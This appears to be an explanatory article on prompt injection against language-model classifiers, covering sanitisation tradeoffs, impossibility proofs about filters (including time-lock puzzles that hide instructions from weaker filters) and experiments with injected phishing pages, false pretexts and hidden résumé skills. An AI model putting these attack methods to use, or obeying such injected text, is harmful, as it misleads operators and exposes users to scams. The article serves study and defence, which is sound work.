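# Input sanitisation and accuracy in models that classify untrusted text

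## How language models classify text they cannot trust

Text classification means giving a piece of text a label, such as spam or not spam, allowed or forbidden, worth an interview or not. Many services now use a large language model for this, giving it a written policy and the text and getting back a label. Much of the text is untrusted, meaning that its author is outside the operator's control and may gain from the label it receives. Such an author can add words meant to make the model depart from the operator's task, which is called prompt injection. Operators can respond by sanitising the text, which means removing, normalising or rewriting parts of it before the classifier reads it. But sanitisation can also remove evidence the classifier needs to find the right label, and it takes time and money.

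A moderation service might use one shared model to check messages for many customers. Suppose a message contains a link to a fake parcel-tracking page, followed by an instruction to the reviewer to approve the message. The customer's policy forbids scams, so the correct label is "violation". This example is fictional, but in March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a closely similar case, the first it had observed of web content written to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

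### From message to label

The service builds its prompt by joining three pieces of text. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, write this for moderation tasks at Meta as

q = concat(instruction, policy, content)

For the scam message, the instruction is to decide whether the message breaks the policy and to answer in a fixed format. The policy defines scams and lists exceptions. The content is the message itself, including its approving sentence. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a model that labels text under whatever policy the operator writes. The guide puts the policy in the system message (the slot for the operator's own text) and the content in the user message. It recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few short borderline examples, and an output that can be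 as simple as 0 or 1.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older moderation classifiers infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples without being given its text, so changing the policy means retraining them. A model that receives the policy with each text suits a shared service better, because every customer can supply different rules. However, the prompt then contains written instructions, and the content being classified can include text meant to override them. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the newer design.

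A language model's raw output is a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small moderation model, keeps the scores of just two tokens. If y is the score of "yes", meaning that the content violates the policy, and n is the score of "no", then the model's safety score is

s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

with a cut at 0.5 between the two labels. Only the difference y − n matters. Suppose the link and the wording of the scam put "yes" three points ahead, which makes s about 0.95. If the approving sentence shifts the difference by four points the other way, s drops to 0.27 and the message goes through. The link still counts towards "yes", but the sentence has outweighed it. An operator need not cut at 0.5, and Liu and colleagues choose the threshold on a validation set, to meet a target for how many violations the service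 catches or how often its flags are right.

Models that write out their reasoning before the label complicate the score. By the time such a model reaches the label, the reasoning often contains the conclusion already, and the probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. The remedy that Liu and colleagues tried is to sample several lines of reasoning r and average over them:

P(label | q) = Σ P(label | r, q) · P(r | q)

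On one of the tasks tested, the benefit of taking more samples levelled off at about four. The bunching of scores can also hide manipulation. An operator who sends only messages with middling scores to human reviewers may never see those in which an approving sentence swayed the model's reasoning, because they can receive near-certain scores.

### Why the content has to stay in the prompt

Programmers met a similar-looking problem in databases nearly thirty years ago. Someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site fixes the command in advance, with an empty slot for the form's text, and passes the text separately, so the database engine never interprets it as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection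 is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models offer no such slot. Instruction, policy and content form one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Operators do put separators between the parts, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that separators do not give the parts different privileges and that untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

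David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure and that operators should reduce its likelihood and impact. Training models to prioritise the operator's instructions helps, but according to David C it imposes a distinction between instructions and other text that the models do not have internally. Researchers can study how far this training can work through proofs about the limits of filters and through measurement.

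Unlike a database, which can store a malicious string without judging it, a classifier has to judge the string. Even if commands and data were perfectly separated, a scammer could still lie in the data, and the classifier could not ignore the data because a label that does not depend on the content is worthless. Classification always needs the untrusted text, whereas many of the tasks for which researchers design defences can be partly done without it. An assistant that books a flight, for example, can often make its plan before it opens any web page, so a defence can keep the page away from the planning step. Wang and colleagues found that many defences for such assistants look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress context, and that they fail on tasks that need the context.

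*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) describes the problem for phishing, where criminals build websites that imitate real ones to collect passwords. The attacker controls the page's code, its visible content and often its address, which are what the detector inspects. But the page still has to work as a phishing page and look ordinary to its victims, just as the scam message still has to carry its link, and these constraints leave the defender something to detect.

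### Four routes from text to label

Text can legitimately influence the label as evidence. The link's address, the false urgency and the request for card details all help show whether the message is a scam. The approving sentence does too, if the model treats it as part of the material under review, because people who send ordinary messages seldom write to the moderators. In their prompt, Koide and colleagues instruct the model not to follow any directive on the page and to use it only as evidence about the page.

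Instruction injection works by putting a command to the model in the text it is classifying. The command may tell the model to approve the text, take on a new role or judge by a less strict standard.

Data injection is hidden or false content that is meant to sway the label but contains no command. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, draw this distinction for résumés, where the typical case is a list of skills that software can extract but a recruiter cannot see. More than 90% of the injections they found were of this sort. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with harmless text too small to read, in one case a whole romance novel. The security researchers who spotted the padding had not seen it work. A false pretext, such as a claim that a phishing page is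 a university's training exercise, is also data injection.

Data injection is hard to sanitise because its wording may be identical to that of honest evidence, and a filter that looks for commands will not detect it. For example, an email may claim to be part of a university phishing exercise, and some universities do run them. Telling a true claim from a false one requires a fact from outside the text or a sign of concealment, such as a mismatch between what a person sees and what the software extracts.

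Finally, text can prevent the model from returning a usable label. It can provoke a refusal, for instance with content that triggers the model's safety training, or induce an answer in a format that the next program cannot parse. In several of the cases that Koide and colleagues examined, the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing although its formal output was corrupt. The effect depends on how the operator handles missing labels. If the service delivers unlabelled messages, the scam reaches its target. If the service holds them, the scam is delayed and the operator has a queue of messages to deal with. Output validation, which checks that the answer has the required fields and permitted values, catches these failures but not a wrong label in the correct format.

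### The available protections

Operators have eight main kinds of protection to choose from, and many services combine several:

- Stripping hidden text removes words that software can extract but a person would not see, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports it among the measures that the security company Barracuda recommends for email.
- Normalising characters converts odd or invisible characters to a standard form, because senders now use invisible ones to break up words before email filters parse them, as Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*.
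- Deleting suspicious passages cuts the sentences that look like injected commands and keeps the rest, which is the aim of *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026).
- Rewriting puts a paraphrase in place of the original, in the hope that the meaning survives and the command does not.
- Extracting fields reduces the text to set entries, such as the job titles and dates in a résumé, and passes only those to the classifier.
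- Marking leaves the text whole but encloses it in tags or delimiters and tells the model that everything inside is data.
- Detecting means running an injection detector, a separate model or set of rules that flags text as containing prompt injection.
- Limiting what the label can trigger keeps costly actions, payments for instance, behind a fixed rule or a person's approval.

Stripping, normalising, deleting, rewriting and extracting are all forms of sanitisation, and each can remove information the classifier could have used. *PISanitizer* (2025), a tool that removes instructions from long texts, cannot distinguish harmless instructions from injected ones. In the scam message, "Click here to confirm your address" is an instruction to the victim, and removing it may remove the best evidence of the scam. Normalising has a milder version of this problem. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible'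 Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* reports Microsoft's advice to normalise text before checking for keywords and to treat unexpected invisible characters as suspicious in themselves. To do both, a service has to record the characters before it removes them.

Extraction can even help the manipulator. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that fabricated qualifications can be more reliable than injected commands, because many hiring systems parse a résumé into fields before they score it, and those fields have a place for an invented skill but not for a command. Lists of forbidden phrases are also weak because, as David C observes, an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

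How much of the text a defence acts on also matters. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only six work on single passages or tokens, while eight reject the whole context once they find an injection. Rejection leaves an assistant's task unfinished, and it leaves a moderation service with an unlabelled message that somebody still has to deal with.

### Counting the errors

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on text that nobody has manipulated. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier labels harmful. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated texts that get the outcome the manipulator wanted, which researchers define separately for each study. Koide and colleagues obtained the counts below by testing OpenAI's GPT-5 with their own defence, which combines marking, a list of brands' genuine web addresses and output validation.

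| Pages shown to the classifier | Trials | Wrong or missing labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, no injection | 50 | 0 | Missed phishing: 0% |
| Harmless websites | 250 | 3 | False positive rate: 1.2% |
| Phishing pages with injection | 2,000 | 5 | Attack success rate: 0.25% |

Clean accuracy across the two sets without injection is 297 out of 300, or 99%. The phishing pages imitated ten famous brands and were easy to recognise, so accuracy would be lower for a service that saw more borderline pages. Koide and colleagues count every output other than the correct label as a successful attack, including refusals and broken formats. Counting only the label "harmless" could give a lower attack success rate from the same outputs.

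A false alarm occurs when the injection detector flags a text that contains no prompt injection, whether or not the text is harmful. For example, a customer might write to a shop, "Please ignore my earlier instructions and send the parcel to my office." The detector may flag this message while the classifier correctly labels it harmless, which counts as a false alarm but not a false positive. If the service blocks everything the detector flags, the message is blocked just as it would be after a false positive. If the service sends flagged messages to a reviewer, the false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

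### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can show that no filter of a certain kind will stop every manipulation, or that a certain design will stop them all, but only under assumptions that a working service may not meet. Controlled experiments show cause and effect. Koide and colleagues, for example, first checked that every model labelled their phishing pages correctly, so the injected text was the likely explanation for later failures. The failure rate also depended heavily on the test material. The same model and defence failed on 0.25% of the constructed pages but on 8.9% when the injections were placed in real phishing sites.

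Benchmarks test many defences on the same collection of texts, which makes comparison fair but means that any gap in the collection affects every test. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to write the injected text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. Field records show what people attempt when they have something at stake. Zhang and colleagues had 196,682 résumés from working hiring systems, far more varied than texts written in a laboratory, and could track the frequency and form of injections over several years. Their count includes only injections their detectors could find, and it does not measure how many changed a hiring decision.

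## Proofs about the limits of shielding a classifier

A sanitiser is a function T that turns an untrusted text X into a cleaned text T(X). The classifier then has to find the correct label Y from T(X) alone. If L* stands for the lowest error rate that any rule could reach, then

L*(Y | T(X)) ≥ L*(Y | X)

so cleaning never makes the label easier to find for an ideal classifier. An ideal classifier that has the raw text could always run T itself and then apply whatever rule works best on cleaned text, and it can also use rules that need the raw text. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, state the inequality for any way of scoring errors and for sanitisers that act partly at random. Their condition is that T(X) depends on the label only through X. A step that looks up the sender's address in a list of genuine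 ones brings in a fact from outside the text, so the inequality does not limit it.

### What deletion costs an ideal classifier

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved when the two sides are equal. They were writing about restoring degraded images, but the mathematics is the same for text. With two labels, cleaning leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged exactly when T never gives the same output for a text whose best label is "violation" and a text whose best label is "allowed". A sanitiser can therefore discard a great deal without reducing that accuracy, as long as it does not merge texts with different best labels.

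Suppose a service receives 220 messages. A suspicious phrase occurs in 20 of them, and 15 of those are abusive. Of the other 200, 10 are abusive. If the phrase is the only useful clue, the most accurate rule labels each group by its majority.

| What the classifier can distinguish | Abusive | Harmless | Best label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the phrase | 15 | 5 | Abusive | 5 |
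| Ordinary messages | 10 | 190 | Harmless | 10 |
| All messages, after deletion | 25 | 195 | Harmless | 25 |

If the phrase is kept, the best rule makes 15 errors. If deleting it makes the two groups indistinguishable, the best rule labels every message harmless and makes 25 errors. False positives fall from five to zero, but missed abusive messages rise from 10 to 25. A better classifier could not prevent the additional errors, because deletion removes the evidence it would need. The service could avoid them by replacing the phrase with a fixed placeholder, which keeps the two groups distinguishable.

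For plain error rates, the loss in accuracy is also at most √(I/2), according to an earlier bound that Omanwar and colleagues generalise. Here I is the information about the label, in natural units, that the raw text carries beyond what the cleaned text carries. In the example, I is about 0.12, so the bound is about 25 percentage points, or 54 extra errors, while the actual number is 10. The bound is loose, but it confirms that removing text barely reduces accuracy when the remaining text already provides almost all the information about the label that the removed part could.

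Whether a deletion does harm also depends on how the customer counts errors. Suppose only eight of the 20 messages with the phrase were abusive. The best rule would then call every message harmless and make 18 errors, with or without the deletion. If a customer instead counts each missed abusive message as three errors and each wrongly blocked message as one, the best rule flags the phrase, for a weighted total of 42, and deletion raises that total to 54. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) calls a reduced version of the input "Bayes-sufficient" if it retains enough information for the best decision, and how much is enough depends on the scoring rule. Minimising the number of errors requires only the more likely label, whereas a rule that rewards accurate probabilities requires the probabilities themselves. On a shared service, a sanitiser that does no harm to a customer who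 wants a yes-or-no answer may therefore harm another who sets a threshold on the classifier's score.

### Why deletion can still help a real model

Now suppose the 15 abusive messages with the phrase also contain a scam link. No other message has the link, and deleting the phrase does not remove it. An ideal classifier flags the link and misses the 10 abusive messages among the ordinary ones, so it makes 10 errors whether or not the phrase is deleted.

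A real model may recognise the link and still follow the phrase, if the phrase is a command to approve the message. Such a model approves all 20 messages that contain the phrase, so it misses those 15 abusive messages as well as the other 10, for 25 errors. After the phrase is deleted, the model receives the links without the command and makes 10 errors. The inequality still holds, because it concerns the lowest error that any rule could reach. Sanitisation can never reduce that minimum, but it can reduce the amount by which a real model's error exceeds it.

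Without the link, the same obedient model would make 25 errors both before and after deletion. Deletion would stop the manipulation but would not catch any more abusive messages. How much a service gains from deleting an injection therefore depends on what other evidence the message contains.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong also give different advice for an ideal classifier and a fixed one. If engineers know how the input was degraded, they should skip restoration and train a classifier on degraded examples. If they do not know, they should keep the classifier fixed and choose the restoration method that leaves the fewest classification errors. The paper proves that a restoration method cannot in general achieve the lowest classification error, the closest match to the original and the most natural output all at once. By the same reasoning, a fluent and faithful paraphrase can still be a poor input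 for a classifier, so an operator should compare sanitisers by how accurately the classifier labels their output.

### Stability and fidelity

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives an early formal statement of the conflict for text. Its defence puts an encoding function α in front of the model g, so that the label for a sentence x is g(α(x)). The encoding needs stability, meaning that a sentence and all its manipulated versions map to the same encoding or to very few, and fidelity, meaning that a model trained on the encodings is still accurate on unmanipulated sentences. Mapping every sentence to one encoding is perfectly stable but makes the classifier useless, while leaving every sentence unchanged gives perfect fidelity and almost no stability.

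Fidelity depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, 2 and 6 can share an encoding if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by three. The same problem arises when a service applies one sanitiser to all its customers' text but the customers have different policies, because a detail that is irrelevant to a spam policy may decide a harassment case.

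The manipulations in this work were typos. An attacker could make one small edit inside every word, leaving the first and last letters alone, which already gives "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million variants. The encoding groups the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replaces each word with its cluster's commonest member. Two words that share a possible typo, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both become "aut", are candidates for the same cluster. A weight γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

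Φ = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

The averages below come from six language-understanding tasks, with Google's older language model BERT as the classifier.

| System | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Encoding built for stability only, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Balanced encoding, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

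The last column covers every permitted typo for the encodings, but only the typos that a limited search found for the other two systems, so the true figures for those two are probably lower. The balanced encoding lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points, but its accuracy under attack is guaranteed for every permitted typo. The typo corrector, which is closer to what most people would mean by cleaning up a text, lowers accuracy on clean text by eight points and gives much weaker protection. On one task, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as γ moved towards fidelity, so neither extreme was best.

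Jones and colleagues note that inserted sentences are harder to cover than typos, and prompt injection usually inserts sentences. If the attacker may insert anything, a perfectly stable encoding must give every message the same output. For any two messages A and B, the text "A B" is both A with B added and B with A added. The encoding must therefore give "A B" the same output as A and the same output as B, which means A and B also share an output. A useful defence has to assume some limit on what attackers insert.

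Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Defense Trilemma* for filters that rewrite prompts. Let D be a filter that leaves every safe text unchanged and turns every unsafe text into a safe one. If u is an unsafe text, its rewrite D(u) is safe, so D leaves D(u) unchanged. D therefore gives the same output for two different texts, u and D(u), which means it destroys information. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

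This merging may be good for an assistant, but whether it harms a classifier depends on which texts merge. The condition for equality that Liu, Zhang and Xiong proved determines which merges do harm. If u is a scam with an approving sentence and D(u) is the same scam without it, both deserve the label "violation" and the classifier loses nothing. If the rewrite also turns the scam into an ordinary delivery notice, the classifier has to give the scam and an honest notice the same label. Bhatt and colleagues add that any logging or attack detection has to happen before the filter runs, because no trace of the attack remains afterwards.

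Bhatt and colleagues' main theorem shows that a continuous filter, meaning one that gives similar prompts similar rewrites, cannot both leave safe prompts unchanged and make every prompt safe. At least some prompts exactly on the safety threshold have safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. Since the filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, continuity means it must leave these threshold prompts unchanged too. Many real filters are not continuous, such as one that deletes a sentence once a detector's score passes a cut-off. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover hard blocklists or systems that may reject a text.

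One of their experiments shows how much depends on this assumption. They mapped prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirectly each asked for something harmful and how much authority it invoked. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. A simulated, discontinuous filter left 55 cells unsafe when it could move a prompt by one grid step, and none when it could move it by eight. With eight steps, the filter could rewrite a prompt into something far from what its author wrote, which is a bigger problem for a classifier than for an assistant.

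### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Besides sanitising the input, developers can make a classifier robust by training it to ignore manipulation. Researchers have disputed whether this must reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that it can, using data they constructed. Each item has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each a random number drawn from a bell curve centred at ηy, very slightly to the label's side of zero. A single weak feature barely helps to predict the label, but when η is at least 3/√d, the average of all d gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

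The attacker may shift every feature by 2η. This barely changes the strong feature, but it moves each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes it look like a genuine feature of the opposite class.

Consider a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier's errors total only 1% of all cases, so within that 5% it can be wrong at most one time in five. In other words, when the strong and weak features disagree it sides with the weak ones at least 80% of the time. Now the attacker takes the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The classifier meets the same pattern of disagreement, sides with the weak features again, and is right at most 20% of the time. That gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. In general, a clean error rate of δ limits robust accuracy to

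p / (1 − p) · δ

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attacker. In moderation, a rough counterpart to this feature is the link in a scam message. The scammer needs the link but can easily change the tone, greeting and length.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. Suppose any two items from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an item by at most r. A manipulated item is then still at least r from every other class and no more than r from its own. A classifier that labels each item by the nearest class can therefore be right on every item, even under attack. (An item exactly halfway between two classes needs a rule for ties.) Yang and colleagues measured four standard image collections and found that, apart from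 a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures, the gap between classes was at least three times the size of the usual attacks.

The two theorems do not contradict each other, because *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras and colleagues, uses overlapping bell curves, which leave no gap between the classes. The paper's abstract on the ICLR conference page describes a tension between robustness and accuracy that "exists", whereas its later text describes one that "may exist". Which theorem is more relevant to moderation depends on whether texts resemble the overlapping curves or the well-separated pictures.

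Yang and colleagues did not measure text, where there are reasons to expect much smaller gaps between classes. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Two identical texts can even deserve different labels, as with the email that claims to be part of a university's phishing exercise. The distance between the classes is then zero, and no classifier that reads only the email can separate them. Outside facts can widen the gap. A list of brands' genuine web addresses, like the one in the defence that Koide and colleagues tested, lets a classifier tell a bank's real message from a copy that differs only in its link.

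Even where the gap exists, engineers may fail to train the classifier that the theorem proves possible. The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse on new pictures than on training pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, narrowed the difference. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

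*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but break when conditions change. It proposes relying on features that cause the label, since those stay predictive. This approach fits the scam link quite well. It helps less with a résumé, because the right label is caused by the applicant's actual skill, and the text contains only the applicant's account of that skill.

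*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds, in simple examples, that if noise changes a model's answer more than half the time, a model that is more accurate on clean inputs is right less often under that noise. With two labels, the noise turns most right answers into wrong ones and most wrong answers into right ones. A scammer differs from such noise because they have no reason to correct a model that already approves the scam.

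### The inseparability theorem

The results so far treat the classifier as a function and do not consider how it works inside. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the design of today's language models, in which the operator's instructions and the untrusted text pass through the same layers. They ask how well anyone could recover a token's provenance, meaning whether it came from the operator or from outside, by looking only at the model's internal representation of it. If both origins are equally common, the lowest possible error is

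½(1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far two probability distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best test of which distribution a sample came from is wrong 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only when TV is 1.

This formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the representations overlap. At the model's input they do, because the word "approve" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, each representation also reflects position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the representations overlap there too. They support this assumption with measurements on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 texts from published system prompts with 300 from user messages. On a different measure of distance, the two sets were 0.61 apart at the first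 layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. These figures are compatible with overlap but do not establish it, because two sets of points can lie close together without overlapping. System prompts and user messages are also about different things, so the comparison does not separate the effect of origin from that of subject matter.

The rest of the proof has two parts. First, attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions, lets untrusted text influence the computation that produces decisions. Second, training covers only finitely many texts, while the same meaning can be written in endlessly many ways, so good behaviour on the training texts cannot guarantee good behaviour on the others. Therefore, no defence working purely inside the shared layers can guarantee what the paper calls semantic-faithful control. Under such control, decisions such as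 refusing, using a tool or routing a request depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text, not on its encoding.

The proof supports the claim that the property is not guaranteed, but not its final conclusion that the property fails for some pair of texts. Similarly, a program that has passed a finite number of tests is not guaranteed to be correct, but it may be. Pant and colleagues also ran a small experiment that tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, against five kinds of injection. Both models refused the harmful request every time, although the length and wording of their answers changed.

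The theorem does not cover several designs. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that meet only at a controlled interface. Another has a structure that prevents untrusted positions from influencing the computation that controls decisions. A third leaves those decisions to a program outside the model. A fourth gives text permanent labels of origin that no user can forge. The paper cites ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different representations from the first layer on, as an early example of the fourth design. Ordinary delimiters do not qualify, because an attacker can type them.

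The theorem matters less for classifiers than its title suggests. Pant and colleagues explicitly allow decisions to depend on the content of untrusted text, and a moderation label must depend on it. The service already knows which words are untrusted because it assembled the prompt, but that doesn't determine the label. Even a model that knew the origin of every word would still have to judge whether the sender was lying.

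It is also hard to decide which texts mean the same. The theorem concerns changes that are irrelevant to the task, such as odd characters or meaningless added strings. In moderation these are often evidence about the sender, so a classifier that labels a message differently because of them may be correct. The theorem still applies when the change is irrelevant but shifts the label, as when a meaningless string turns "violation" into "allowed". An operator with a conventional model cannot claim a proof that this will never happen.

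*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model as untrusted and using conventional software to block forbidden actions. This works well against an agent that tries to send a password to a stranger, but not against a moderation model that wrongly answers "allowed", because "allowed" is one of its two permitted answers. Outside software can restrict what happens after a wrong label, but it would have to judge the message itself to correct the label.

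### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many services screen prompts with a detector that uses much less compute than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this arrangement cannot always work. The filter in their proof can send the model prompts beforehand, but it runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It must also let harmless prompts through, because otherwise it could be safe by rejecting everything.

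The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody knows how to shortcut. In a well-known version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result, so extra computers do not help. The attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs for too little time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

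The model in this proof is specially constructed to behave this way. The theorem shows that there is a language model that no much faster filter can protect, but it does not show that any model in use is like that. Ball and colleagues accept that the construction may be "contrived", but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a fair reason to take the result seriously as a warning, but it does not show how likely the weakness is in an ordinary moderation model.

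Further theorems in the paper cover stronger filters, under stronger assumptions about the model. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter slower than the model fails, provided the filter cannot break standard cryptography. Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can build prompts whose harmful effect survives a filter limited to those edits. A paraphraser that must preserve the meaning of honest messages is limited in this way.

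In the proof, the puzzle hides everything harmful about the prompt, but a scam message still has to show the victim its link. A filter that uses little compute might therefore miss the hidden command to approve the message and still detect the scam. This means the theorem limits injection detectors more than it limits a second, independent check for the violation. The defender's advantage shrinks when the harmful text is meant only for the model, as with skills hidden in a résumé.

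### Possible failures and frequent failures

None of these theorems predicts how many messages a service will mislabel. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, prove that prompts close to the safety threshold occupy a region of nonzero size, and give a formula for its minimum size. If the band of safety scores that counts as close is 0.1 wide, and the score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, that minimum is about 0.002 in two dimensions and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in ten. The real region may be far larger, and attackers may search for it deliberately, but the formula can't be used to determine either.

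The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows why an operator needs the missing numbers. One classifier in it scores 99% on clean data and at most 19% under attack, while the other scores 95% on both. Suppose the first reaches its limit of 19%, and attackers manipulate a share b of all texts. Its overall accuracy is then

0.99 − 0.80b

which equals 95% when b is 5%. If fewer than one text in 20 is manipulated, the fragile classifier makes fewer errors overall, though more of them are errors that somebody wanted. If attackers often fall short of the worst case, the break-even share is higher still. An operator can learn b only by examining incoming texts, and can learn how close attackers come to the worst case only by testing the model.

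## Experiments on text written to change its own label

Koide and colleagues built 2,000 phishing pages to measure how often injected text changes a phishing detector's label. Each page imitated the login page of one of ten famous brands and contained one of 25 injected messages in one of eight places. Visitors could not see some of those places, such as comments in the page's code, and would probably overlook the rest. The messages fell into five categories: false pretexts, attempts to give the model a new role, content meant to trigger a refusal, requests for a different output format, and demands for extremely long answers. The model received the page's code, a screenshot and the address. Every address was a string of random letters, which made the pages easier to recognise as phishing.

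### Four models and three prompts

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast with reasoning off, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 27B, the smallest of the four. Each was tested with three prompts. The short prompt contained only the question of whether the site was phishing. The detailed prompt was based on an earlier phishing detector and included instructions for inspecting the site's address, appearance and code. The protected prompt was part of InjectDefuser, the researchers' defence, which marks untrusted content, supplies brands' web addresses and validates the model's output. The markers contain an unpredictable identifier, so a page cannot easily fake the end of the untrusted content.

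The attack success rates below come from the 2,000 pages, and refusals and malformed answers count as successful attacks. The false positive rates come from 250 harmless websites.

| Model | Attack success: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | False positives: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
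| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser made every model harder to manipulate, but Llama 4 still failed on six in ten pages. The detailed prompt made GPT-5 much better and Grok 4 Fast worse, so adding instructions about phishing is not a reliable defence against injection.

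False pretexts worked best, succeeding with the short prompt on 58.3% of pages against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. A pretext may still mislead a model that has learned to ignore commands in untrusted text. Text that visitors could not see generally succeeded more often than visible text. Models that read screenshots well were also exposed to faint injected text that weaker models missed. In a separate test, the researchers put the injection only in the page's address. With the short prompt, it succeeded against GPT-5 on 20% of 200 pages, though it never worked on Gemma 3.

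The researchers also added injections to 25 real phishing sites, making 225 versions. With InjectDefuser, the attack success rate was 8.9% for GPT-5, 25.8% for Grok 4 Fast, 48.0% for Llama 4 and 20.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-5 did worse on the real sites than on the constructed pages, while Llama 4 and Gemma 3 did better, so the real sites were not harder for every model. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the real sites received only three of the five categories of message, in three kinds of place.

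### Why the same protection costs a weak model more

InjectDefuser reduced GPT-5's false positives from four harmless sites to three, but raised Gemma 3's from about 16 to 63. Grok 4 Fast's count changed by two sites and Llama 4's by four, which could easily be chance.

A warning about manipulation can help a model recognise and disregard injected text, which leaves harmless pages unaffected. It can also make the model more likely to flag any page, so that it catches some manipulated pages but also flags harmless ones that look a little odd. The 250 sites came from the least popular part of a list of a million, where unfamiliar names and untidy code are common. Koide and colleagues attribute the errors on harmless pages to how well a model can tell malicious instructions from harmless irregularities. Gemma 3's figures fit a general increase in flagging, but the test covered all of InjectDefuser's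 parts together, so it does not show which part caused the increase.

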